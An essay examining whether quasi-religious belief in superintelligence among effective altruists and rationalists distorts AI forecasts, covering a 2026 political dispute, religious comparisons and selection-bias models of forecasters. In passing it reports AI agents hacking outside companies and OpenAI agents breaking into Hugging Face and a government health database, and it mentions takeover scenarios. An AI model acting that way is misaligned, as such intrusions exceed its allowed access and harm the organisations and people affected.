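# Effective altruism, quasi-religious belief in superintelligence, and bias in AI forecasts

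## What the objection claims, and about whom

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some AI forecasters and many advocates of AI safety expect it within years or a few decades, and some of them fear that it will end in catastrophe. Critics object that this belief resembles religious belief in the end times, that it skews the forecasts, and that outsiders should therefore trust the forecasts less. They mostly criticize effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and time do the most good. Part of the movement funds and staffs AI safety work. The critics also include the rationalist community in their objection. This community formed around the website LessWrong, overlaps with EA, and was discussing superintelligence when few others took the idea seriously.

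The objection existed before politics made it famous. Mathur recounts in *P(doom)* (2026) that the philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the label TESCREAL in 2023. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which Torres and Gebru treat as one lineage of overlapping subcultures. In September 2026 the US government took up a cruder version of the objection.

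### The dispute of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, credits Coxon's letter with making many people worry about the end of the world for the first time. AI agents had also recently hacked several outside companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk all called for slower development.

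President Trump responded on Monday 14 September. In a series of posts, he called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and a hoax, like the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments, as Basu reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026). The same day he told a conference of technology executives that the robots would not be taking over. The Defense Department then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Its under secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a deep-rooted and "pretty dystopian" ideology, according to Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", using a term for people who expect AI to bring catastrophe. He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to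 the election season.

The following week, a memo circulated in the White House, as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. Its author, an outside political adviser to Trump, portrayed EA as a fringe, cultish collective that had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei as one of the builders. Curi and Caputo also found Democrats who dislike EA, including a donor who has invested in an AI company. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued from the left that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth. Torres, who once moved in the same academic circles as effective altruists, calls EA "a dangerous cult" in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026).

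Much of this has no bearing on forecasts. A movement could care too much about shrimp (one of the memo's complaints) or flatter billionaires and still be right about what computers will be able to do in 2030. The charge of hoax is also hard to reconcile with the charge of faith, because people running a hoax don't believe what they say. Any evidence that safety advocates are sincere therefore counts against Sacks's "psyop" claim but not against the religious comparison. The wording closest to that comparison is in *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy*, where the newsletter writer Johnson (2026) described a movement centred on the "millenarian arrival of a Machine God".

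Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis, but that it would be false to equate EA with it because global health has received much more money for years. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work helped to inspire the movement, went further in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), arguing that EA had been right about AI for some time. He cited its members' warnings a decade ago that AI would not necessarily do as people wished, and the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI agents at the AI company Hugging Face and an Australian government health database. His point about misbehaving software is fair, but it gives much weaker support to any particular date for superintelligence or to a prediction of extinction.

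Scribner notes that neither Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, nor his sister Daniela, its president, identifies as an effective altruist, though *Time* found deep EA ties among the company's early staff and funders. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading proponent of EA who works at Anthropic. Torres counts Dario Amodei among the very first effective altruists. These statements are compatible, because a person can drop the label, or never adopt it, and still have friends in the movement and share its ideas. The ideas matter more than the label when judging a forecast, and a forecaster's membership is weak evidence for or against the forecast.

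### How effective altruism came to fund AI safety

EA initially focused on poverty. In 1972 Singer argued that anyone who would ruin a pair of shoes to save a child drowning in a shallow pond has the same reason to give money that would save a child far away. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the idea as treating charity like a maths problem about how many lives each dollar saves. The movement spread through universities and online communities in the 2010s, and its chief causes included malaria and farm animal welfare.

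Effective altruists became concerned with AI through longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. Suppose a project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If a trillion more people would live in the future if humanity survives, counting them too raises the figure to about a million. By this reasoning, work to prevent extinction can be as valuable as distributing bed nets, even when the danger is improbable. Superintelligence became one of the dangers longtermists took most seriously.

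This argument does not include a date for the arrival of superintelligence. Someone who accepts it could fund AI safety while thinking superintelligence unlikely before 2100, so EA funding for AI safety does not show that the donors were confident it would arrive soon. Many did become confident of this, but that took further evidence or persuasion.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close links to EA and now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI a reported $30 million in 2017. Many EA adherents took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Forlini attributes this to their belief that AI could both greatly advance humanity and do great harm. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 badly damaged EA, because FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried, later convicted of fraud, had been the movement's public face. EA has since recovered some ground. *Misanthropic altruism*, a hostile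 essay in Compact, puts the money that six EA-aligned grantmakers deployed in 2025 at $1.25 billion.

The rationalist community was interested in superintelligence from the start, whereas EA took it up as one cause among several. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had already written for years about the danger of machines more intelligent than their makers when he started LessWrong in 2009 as a place to discuss how to reason well. Many people now belong to both communities, which is partly why critics seldom separate them.

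### Four groups under one name

The word "doomer" and the phrase "AI believers" cover at least four sorts of people, with different jobs and different reasons to err.

Safety advocates try to prevent harm from AI through technical research or campaigns for regulation. Some of them want nothing to do with EA. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and calls for humanists to take the lead. Professional forecasters put probabilities on events and dates, and the careful ones check how accurate their forecasts were. They include superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments (mostly on short-range political and economic questions), and specialists such as the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, some of whom come from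 the rationalist community.

Company leaders know things about unreleased systems that outsiders don't, but they also gain when investors believe that powerful AI is near. The objection runs into difficulty with accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, because some of them expect superintelligence just as soon as the doomers do and look forward to it. Johnson says some rationalists are optimists who want to speed AI up, while others, including Yudkowsky, think it will end the world. Some accelerationists don't need to believe superintelligence is near. Basu counts Trump as an accelerationist from the start, and the reasons given are a race with China, data centres and a booming stock market.

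A person can belong to two groups at once. Amodei, for example, runs a company that sells AI and also warns about what AI may do. So the likely direction of a person's bias is hard to infer from their job title, let alone from the movement they belong to.

Belief in near superintelligence is found in all four groups. Giella reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence was coming soon and that leaders must not hand society over to it. Meta is not among the companies that Forlini says attract effective altruists. Concern about the outcome is even more widespread. In a *Politico* poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, while Singer puts the size of EA at tens of thousands of people worldwide.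 The poll measured perceived danger, though, not whether or when respondents expect superintelligence.

This spread defeats the simple version of the objection, that only EA's members believe such things. But the belief may still have started in EA and the rationalist community and spread through their staff and grants, which is a subtler version of the objection. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who was at an EA conference in October, gave that version some support while meaning to praise the movement. He told the news agency AFP, in an article carried by eNCA, that without the pioneers of AI safety nobody would take the issue very seriously even today.

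Using the word "superintelligence" is now a weaker sign that someone believes in it. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that on 29 September Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for all AI. The order also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (Newsroom America, 2026) shows that by mid-November the Department of War, which had denounced effective altruism, had a Super Intelligence Office. An American official who now speaks of superintelligence may mean an ordinary chatbot. The forecasts at issue concern superintelligence in the older, far more demanding sense.

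### Resemblance, distortion, discount

The objection packs three claims into one.

The first, resemblance, is that belief in superintelligence shares features with religion, especially with millennialism, the belief that an imminent and total transformation of the world will bring salvation, catastrophe or both. Scholars of religion have worked out the comparison in some detail. The second, distortion, is that the belief, or the hopes, fears and friendships that surround it, moves people's forecasts away from what their evidence supports. The test is whether the same person, with the same evidence but without the belief, would have given a different answer. The third, discount, is advice to everyone else to give these forecasts less weight than they would otherwise deserve.

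A belief about AI can resemble a religious doctrine without biasing the forecasts of those who hold it. A seismologist might belong to a church that teaches that the world will end in an earthquake. The doctrine closely matches the subject of her work, but if she reads the instruments as any colleague would, her hazard map will be the same as theirs. The match is a good reason to check the map for bias, but finding any requires examining the map itself.

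A forecaster's beliefs can also distort a forecast without giving readers a reason to discount it. If the forecaster publishes the data and the calculation, a reader can find the step that optimism or dread distorted, correct it, and use the rest. Discounting the forecast further for the forecaster's beliefs would then count the same fault twice. A reader who turns from a safety advocate with a creed to a chief executive with shares to sell has also replaced one source of distortion with another, and may be no better off.

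It may also be right to trust a forecast less when the people making it don't resemble a religious group at all. Sales forecasts, for example, call for caution for reasons unrelated to religion.

Duncan's essay moves quickly from the first claim to the third. It discusses how a community devoted to clear thinking came to produce "salvation stories", along with abusive experiments and worse, and why that history matters now that its alumni ask for public trust on AI. The abuses might be reason enough to trust the alumni less, since they are evidence of bad judgement. The salvation stories are a reason only if they changed what the alumni predict, which would have to be shown separately.

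### Three different forecasts

People on both sides also conflate three predictions: how fast AI capabilities will grow over the next two years, when superintelligence will arrive, and whether it will end in disaster.

A forecast of AI capabilities can be checked soon. If someone predicts that by a given December AI will complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day, anyone can check in December. The arrival of superintelligence is harder to date, because forecasters have to extend present trends past anything yet observed and guess whether progress will stall or whether AI that does AI research will speed it up. Many forecasters therefore give dates for an earlier milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work. Definitions of AGI vary, so two people who expect the same progress can give dates many years apart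 if one uses a stricter definition.

A forecast of when AI will reach such a milestone is called a timeline. The best timelines give a probability for each date, such as a 10% chance of AGI by 2028, a 50% chance by 2035 and an 80% chance by 2050. A headline writer could truthfully report this forecast as "AGI possible by 2028" or as "AGI may be decades away", so a single year quoted from a timeline means little without its probability.

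Whether superintelligence would lead to disaster is a further question. The answer depends on whether people can control such a system, what it would aim at and how governments would respond, and there are no past cases to count. Belief can influence answers to this question the most because there is the least data. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, treats AI safety and AI doom as different things. Singer thinks the danger is real enough to deserve whole careers but still writes "I am not an AI doomer". Trump called the fear of a takeover a hoax in September, then in early December called the technology "indeed super" and perhaps at times "too super". These statements don't contradict each other, because someone can think AI is very capable without holding a view on whether it will end in disaster.

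Suppose Ana gives a 60% chance of superintelligence by 2035 and a 5% chance of disaster if it comes. Her chance of disaster from superintelligence that arrives by 2035 is 0.60 × 0.05, or 3%. Ben gives only a 20% chance of superintelligence by then but a 50% chance of disaster if it comes, so his figure is 0.20 × 0.50, or 10%. Ben is the doomer, even though Ana has the shorter timeline. Now suppose a critic proves that wishful or fearful thinking doubled Ben's estimate of superintelligence by 2035 from 10% to 20%. Correcting it lowers his chance of disaster to 5%, which is still above Ana's because his 50% hasn't changed. Lowering that 50% would take an argument about control and motives, which evidence that Ben gets his dates wrong does not provide.

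## How far the belief resembles a religion

Two scholars compared predictions about AI with religious prophecy in 2008, a year before LessWrong and Giving What We Can existed. They were not writing about effective altruists or today's forecasters. Critics have since applied the comparison to one group after another, sometimes without enough evidence that it fits.

### Where the comparison comes from

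In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Robert Geraci, who studies religion, compared popular science books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found that both kinds of writers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect people to be transformed so they can live there in purified bodies. In the AI version, people escape their bodies by uploading their minds into machines, and evolution replaces God in guaranteeing that this will happen. The comparison is good evidence about those books, since anyone can check the passages. But it covers a few enthusiasts writing for the public, so it is weak evidence about someone who uses test results to estimate when AI will automate programming.

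Geraci soon argued, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, that belief in transcendently intelligent computers and mind uploading had become ubiquitous in Western discussion of AI because apocalyptic beliefs pervade the culture. That may well explain why the public likes these ideas, but not how a particular forecaster arrived at a particular date.

James Hughes was an insider, a director of the World Transhumanist Association, which promoted using technology to overcome the limits of the human body. His chapter, *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (2008), appeared in a volume co-edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) later brought the case for AI danger to a wide readership. Hughes defined millennialism as the expectation that the present world will end and a perfect one will replace it, with a redeemer to cast down the evil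 and raise up the righteous. He didn't think it needed a god, so he included revolutionary socialism and fascism, which appealed to science, the people or the state.

Hughes worried mainly that millennial thinking leads people to overestimate or underestimate catastrophic risks and to respond to them badly. *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (Cannon, 2008) lists the four habits he warned against: utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, fatalist passivity and exclusive messianism (roughly, the belief that one chosen person or group will bring about the good ending). Hughes drew these from the history of such movements, not from measurements of anyone's estimates. He also expected that a grounded assessment of the risk would remain once people had put these habits aside, a much milder conclusion than later critics reached.

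The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made the comparison in a talk to programmers, *Superintelligence* (2016). He asked them to imagine visitors in funny robes who announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. Someone taking the inside view would weigh the visitors' arguments on their merits, while someone taking the outside view would notice the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, and decide that this is a cult however good the arguments sound. Cegłowski applied both views to AI risk. He first offered about a dozen objections to the arguments, including that nobody can define intelligence and that people can't even build a secure webcam. Then, taking the outside view, he called the belief a form of religion whose followers build their own god.

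Cegłowski's evidence was his own knowledge of the industry and some quotations from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The weak point in his argument is that programmers who worry about superintelligence mostly lack the obvious outward signs of a cult, such as robes. The signs he did find, such as urgency, enormous stakes and requests for money, are also present in a campaign against a pandemic.

In *The AI messiah* (2022), a post on EA's own forum, Ryan Briggs imagines a stranger who announces that God is coming to Earth, maybe in 200 years but maybe in 20. If people have prepared, they will enjoy heaven on earth, and if they haven't, everyone will die or worse. Briggs thought most arguments for spending heavily on AI alignment (research on making AI do what people intend) had the same form. Humanity had heard many such claims and all of them had been wrong, so he gave this one very close to zero weight.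 Surveys of experts in or near the community would hardly change his mind, because trusting the believers' own experts would have misled him in the past.

The conclusion then depends on which past claims go on the list. Commenters proposed adding warnings that sounded outlandish but were right, such as a physicist's warning in 1942 that atomic weapons were coming, a doctor's in January 2020 that a new disease could kill millions, and a scout's report to an Aztec ruler in 1519 that strangers had landed on the coast. Briggs replied that he meant only claims about a god-like creature that brings heaven to the prepared and death to the unprepared.

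The record of that narrower group is dismal, but part of this is unavoidable. Nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so the list would contain only failures even if some of the risks had been real. This doesn't explain the failed predictions of paradise, since people would have been alive to record a correct one. Briggs's argument is therefore stronger against predictions of paradise than against warnings of extinction, and safety advocates stress the warnings.

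Gebru and Torres write mainly about the people building AI. Their paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, tries to explain why companies want to build AGI, and much of the explanation concerns eugenics. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Oduro restate its religious argument, which is that the bundle pairs utopia with apocalypse, as Christianity does, because a technology able to remake the cosmos could also destroy humanity. The evidence is mostly about who read, funded and worked with whom. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres grants that Microsoft and Google are after profit, but considers the ideology just as integral to the AI race. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, objects in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) that the account is "highly polemical" and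 ignores other strands in the history of AI.

Torres can also speak from experience. They grew up evangelical, left the faith, and took up transhumanism, which filled what they have called "a religion-shaped hole". They now call themself an "ardent apostate". This is direct evidence that the belief can take the place of religion in someone's life, but it comes from one person, and people who leave a movement in anger don't always describe it fairly.

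By September 2026, the comparison with religion had extended well beyond forecasters. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) described a "cult of AI" whose important members are billionaires, above all Elon Musk. The evidence includes SpaceX's pitch to investors and Musk's prediction at the World Economic Forum that AI would be smarter than all of humanity combined within five years. Maréchal calls this hype grounded in real belief. However, a pitch to investors is poor evidence that the belief is real, because a chief executive stands to gain from making it.

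### Imminent transformation, salvation and doom

The expectation of imminent transformation is the easiest feature to document, since believers have published dates for it. Farrell's 2023 essay *The Singularity is Nigh!* traces this expectation to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that people would create superhuman intelligence within three decades. The futurist Ray Kurzweil later put the turning point in 2045. Both called it the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and ordinary history ends.

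Many safety advocates, company leaders and accelerationists expect a transformation of this kind, but the word covers very different expectations. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist who attacked Torres's label in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, told Religion News Service that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects AI to change things as the internet did. Many safety advocates expect AI that could kill everyone, or else dismantle the asteroid belt to house immortal "superbeings". Only the second expectation is millennial. Professional forecasters fit the description even less well. Someone who gives superintelligence an 80% chance by 2050 accepts a 20% chance that it will come later or never, and people don't usually express that kind of doubt about the Second Coming.

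Hope of salvation is well documented among transhumanists and early rationalists. Cegłowski counted four ways superintelligence might make people immortal: medical nanotechnology, brain scans, reconstruction from other people's memories, and backups kept by whoever runs the simulation we may be living in. Torres adds cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later technology will revive them. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay from within the LessWrong community, describes the site as driven by "the age-old quest to defeat death". Because insiders and critics agree that the community wants this, it is probably true.

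Predictions of doom are just as easy to find, but they fit the religious pattern only in part. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, a reference article, groups the optimists with postmillennialists, Christians who believe that human effort will bring about the golden age, and the pessimists with apocalyptic thinkers. It also describes a moderate view, in which technology improves life without making anyone immortal. Under Hughes's definition, a perfect world must follow the destruction, so someone who expects AI simply to kill everyone believes in an apocalypse without redemption. Yudkowsky once wanted to hasten the singularity and now warns that it would be fatal. That combination of hope and fear looks much more like millennialism than fear alone does. It is unknown how many forecasters privately hope for immortality, and none of the critics above surveyed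 them.

### A godlike agent

Critics describe superintelligence as having the attributes of a god. Cegłowski describes it as omnipotent, omniscient, and either benevolent or the Devil, depending on how well the programmers did their work. Maréchal describes it as also sentient. In SSRC's *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot applies Geraci's reading to today's doomers and writes of a "quasi-magical entity".

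A system could meet the usual definition of superintelligence without feeling anything, and it would still need chips, electricity and time to run experiments. It also fits the role of a messiah poorly, because believers know what the messiah wants, whereas safety advocates worry because nobody knows what the AI would want. One commenter on Briggs's post thought the story was closer to a sorcerer summoning a demon.

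The critics have a stronger case against the older philosophical writing. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, complains that Bostrom explains how a superintelligent program might take over the world without explaining how it would come to exist. An all-powerful being with an unexplained origin does look theological. Much of the forecasting since Bostrom's work has been an attempt to supply that explanation by estimating how much computing power, data and automated research superintelligence would require.

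AI companies have treated AGI sometimes as an object of awe and sometimes as a financial target. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*, Ilya Sutskever led chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office when he was OpenAI's chief scientist. A leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. The chant is a ritual by any ordinary standard, but it is an anecdote about one laboratory and is not evidence of how its staff estimated when AGI would arrive.

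### Texts, missions and enemies

Rationalists have founding texts and a founder. Yudkowsky wrote much of what early members read, including a *Harry Potter* novel of 660,000 words that teaches his ideas about reasoning. Sam Altman has credited him with getting many people interested in AGI and called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Accelerationists, some of whom think the danger from AI is small, have gone further in imitating religion, perhaps partly as a joke. Farrell counted 113 uses of "we believe" in Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which also has a list of patron saints, and notes that effective accelerationists describe their movement as a "meta-religion".

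A canon is weak evidence of faith, because secular fields have canons too. Economists have Adam Smith and Keynes, and biologists have Darwin. A text works as scripture when readers feel unable to reject it, and a word count or list of influences cannot show whether they feel that way.

Briggs's evidence for a mission that reorders people's lives came from EA as a whole. Its members pledge money much as churchgoers tithe, many keep special diets, and they meet in small groups to discuss key texts. But the pledges and diets mostly come from EA's older causes, poverty and farm animals. These habits therefore show that belonging to EA is demanding, but not that believing in superintelligence is.

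Cegłowski argues that if trillions of future lives depend on AI, then politics, malaria and starving children all come second, and "it's not rational to work on any other problem". Some people have changed careers on roughly these grounds, and a few may have turned to violence. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home, and prosecutors charged a 20-year-old who had cited Yudkowsky's influence and feared that AI would cause extinction. His parents and lawyer say that he has a history of mental illness, and safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack. The case is evidence that the belief can be linked to violence in one troubled person, but not of how most believers behave, let alone whether their forecast dates are right.

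The sharp divisions are between factions within the group rather than between the group and outsiders. Andreessen called safety advocates an "apocalypse cult" on the day of the attack. Brennan has been to parties where "half of the party thinks that the other half is driving humanity extinct", and observed that Lutherans most hate a different kind of Lutheran. Farrell likewise treats the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists as a schism within one faith. Yet the two sides go to the same parties and have friends at the same companies, which would be unusual in a sect that shuns unbelievers. The critics also divide people into allies and opponents. Lazar accuses Gebru and Torres of using social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. Torres disputes the charge of being polemical, and says there is good reason to be upset.

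### What fits badly

Religious prophets and AI forecasters both give dates, but a forecast of superintelligence can be partly checked before its date arrives. The followers of William Miller, an American preacher, expected the Second Coming in 1843 and then in 1844, but in 1840 they had nothing to measure that could show whether it was on schedule. A forecast of superintelligence for the 2030s implies something about what AI should be able to do in the years before. For example, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", defined as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. Any dispute over whether a company had reached that point would be about engineering.

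The same group published the model behind its dates, so readers who disagree with an assumption can change it and see how the dates change. Believers can't do this with a revelation, though a forecaster's convictions can still influence the model's inputs. The group has also offered money to people who find its errors, and in 2022 effective altruists ran a contest with cash prizes for criticism of their own movement, something churches rarely do. A cynic could object that insiders choose the winners, and the objection has some force unless the prizes lead people to change their estimates.

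Religions also contain open disagreement, so disagreement alone does not show that the belief is unlike a religion. Catholics and Lutherans argued for centuries without either side doubting that God exists. Disputes among safety advocates over how to survive superintelligence would be similar, but they also dispute whether it is coming soon, or at all. When Briggs told the EA Forum that he gave the central argument almost no weight, commenters answered with counterexamples, and several thanked him for writing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (Gray, 2017), which went through the talk's arguments in order. These replies suggest that people thought the objections might be worth answering. Even Grba, who finds religiosity throughout the field, concedes that effective altruism and the study of existential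 risks "are not monolithic".

Some of the best evidence on the field's daily work comes from Silva and Oduro, who used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4% over that period. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 94% relied on automated metrics, and only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Silva and Oduro criticize this narrowness, particularly the neglect of racism. But scoring models on tests is engineering work, whatever the researchers believe about the end of the world. Few of these papers predict when superintelligence will arrive, so the figures describe the field's research and not its forecasting.

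### Religion in general and millennialism in particular

The best-known reply to such comparisons is that anything can be compared to a religion. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander began *Is Everything A Religion?* (2015) with the claim that environmentalism is a religion, because it has sins (driving gas-guzzling SUVs), taboos (genetically modified food), an apocalypse (global warming) and a weekly ritual (recycling). He then listed other supposed religions, including liberalism, conservatism, communism, capitalism, transhumanism, Apple and the UNIX operating system.

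This is a good reply to part of the case. Suppose that nine in ten movements with a true central claim have revered founders, important texts and a low opinion of outsiders, as do nine in ten with a false one. These features are then no evidence of whether a movement's claim is true. A commenter in the LessWrong debate *Is Rationalism a Religion?* suspected that people use the word "religion" to call their opponents dogmatic without saying so. Critics who mean that should look for people who ignore evidence, because founders and texts are poor evidence of dogmatism.

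The answer also depends on how religion is defined. *Is Everything A Religion?* (2018), a later blog post with the same title as Alexander's, sorts the definitions that scholars use. Some require a single factor, such as belief in the supernatural, which belief in superintelligence doesn't involve because computers are ordinary matter. Others combine a few factors, such as belief in the supernatural, costly displays of commitment and the group's influence on its members. EA would meet the commitment criterion and perhaps the influence one. Still others use a longer list and count a movement as a religion if it meets, say, seven of ten criteria, so the result depends on the threshold the scholar chooses.

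Critics can avoid the dispute over religion by speaking instead of millennialism, the expectation that the present world will end and a perfect one will follow. Of the items on Alexander's list, the term excludes Apple and UNIX, because hardly anyone expects that of an operating system. It still covers communism, hopes for the singularity, and fear of AI where people combine it with hope of paradise. The category is narrow enough to be meaningful, and critics can check for Hughes's four habits.

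The belief shows some of these religious traits more clearly than others. Utopian optimism is plain in Kurzweil and in Andreessen's manifesto. Yudkowsky's near-certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone may be apocalyptic pessimism, though good arguments can also make a person pessimistic. Some company leaders come close to exclusive messianism when they say that AI is dangerous and that they should therefore be the ones to build it. Cegłowski complained of an industry "full of rich dudes who think they are Batman". Fatalist passivity is largely missing, since believers have founded research institutes and lobbied governments to try to prevent the worst.

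A recent psychological study gives a reason not to assume that the four habits occur together. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that people's beliefs about the end of the world affect whether they want to prevent global threats or ignore them. According to UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, those who thought that divine forces control the apocalypse were less likely to support preventive measures. Safety advocates think that people are causing the danger and can stop it, so they may share the preacher's sense that the end is near without sharing the preacher's reasons to wait. However, the study examined what people want done about a threat, not how well they estimate its probability.

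The habits Hughes describes have the same limitation, since they concern catastrophic risks and not when superintelligence might arrive. A critic who claims that millennial thinking makes forecasters expect superintelligence too soon needs a further argument.

A religious origin doesn't show whether forecasts about superintelligence are sound. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an essay on the EA Forum, traces Gebru and Torres's talk of millenarianism to theological and ideological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. If descent from Christian prophecy discredited the forecasts, their criticism would be discredited on the same grounds. An idea's origin counts against it only when the people who hold it now have no better reason to believe it, and finding that out requires examining their reasons.

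A community's resemblance to a religion is a reason to look for bias in its members' forecasts, but it doesn't show how large the bias is or in which direction. Suppose two forecasters, both living in a community with every feature described above, give a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2035. Without the community's hopes and fears, one would still have said 40% and the other would have said 15%. The second forecast is therefore 25 points too high because of the community, and the first needs no correction, though the resemblance is the same for both. A forecaster who dreads sounding like a doomsday preacher may instead give too low a number. Torres's "religion-shaped hole" suggests looking for bias first in the people whom the subject attracts.

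## Who becomes an AI forecaster

People often choose to forecast superintelligence because they already suspect it is coming, while most people who expect little from AI find other work. Because of this selection effect, forecasters as a group can hold skewed views even if none of them reasons badly. Critics can defend this explanation of how belief could enter AI forecasts more easily than any other, because it doesn't accuse anyone of faith, fear or dishonesty.

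### How selection shifts the average

*Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, which studies predictions about AI, gives the standard version of the argument. It assumes that when a person expects human-level AI depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as their general optimism and their understanding of technological history. It argues that optimists, which in this literature means people who expect AI sooner, whether or not they welcome it, are more likely to become AI researchers. Among AI researchers, those who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to work on AGI. They learn a great deal about AI but keep some of their initial optimism, so their predictions are earlier than those of randomly chosen people who had learned just as much.

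A simple model gives a sense of the size. Suppose people's first guesses about the time until AGI follow a bell curve with a mean of 30 years and a standard deviation of 10, so that about two-thirds of them say between 20 and 40 years. Only the most optimistic tenth enter the field. Then

mean of entrants = m − σ · φ(z) / p

where m is the mean of the whole population, σ is the standard deviation, p is the share who enter, z is the cut-off in standard deviations from the mean, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that cut-off. For the earliest tenth, p is 0.1, z is about −1.28 and φ(z) is about 0.1755. The entrants' mean is therefore 30 − 10 × 1.755, or about 12.5 years. The field expects AGI in less than half the time that the population does, though nobody has changed their mind about anything.

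Entrants then study the subject. If what they learn halves the initial gap between their mean forecast and the population's, their mean rises to about 21 years, still nine years below the population mean.

AI Impacts found that the small, self-selected groups supply most forecasts, since 80% of the surveys it had recorded targeted AI or AGI researchers. The skew would do little harm if every group supplied forecasts in proportion to its size. Suppose that entrants in the example, before any learning, supply 80% of the published forecasts and everyone else supplies 20%. The people who stayed out have a mean of about 32 years, so the published average is about 16 years, roughly half the average person's estimate. Self-selection also makes the outsiders lean late, but only by two years, because there are nine times as many of them.

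The example is too strong in one respect, because people pick careers for many reasons. Suppose instead that interest in AI work has a correlation of only 0.3 with a person's timeline, where 1 would mean that interest depended on nothing else. The most interested tenth would then have a mean timeline of about 25 years. That much selection would still matter, but it could not shorten a forecast from 30 years to 10.

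Several weak filters can also combine into a strong one. A student might hear the case for AI risk at an EA meetup, apply for a grant, and later start publishing forecasts. If each of these three steps keeps the more optimistic half of those who reach it, an eighth remain, and their mean timeline is about 13.5 years. But EA may filter only weakly on dates, because the longtermist case for AI safety doesn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon. EA probably selects more for concern about disaster than for short timelines.

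The 30 years in the example is only the average opinion, which may be wrong. If good evidence pointed to 15 years, the entrants would be closer to it than the public, and learning more would move them towards 15 rather than back towards 30. The model shows that a self-selected group will differ from everyone else, but it can't show who is right.

AI Impacts limits the argument to predictions that rest on personal judgement. Someone who follows an explicit procedure that others can verify should get the same answer whatever drew them to the subject. But most of the predictions it had collected seemed to depend heavily on judgement.

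### The misread spreadsheet

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed a large set of public predictions, gathered by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), about when human-level AI would arrive. In a well-known paper, they wrongly concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts', and the error stood for four years. The finding seemed to suggest that AI researchers have no special knowledge of the timing.

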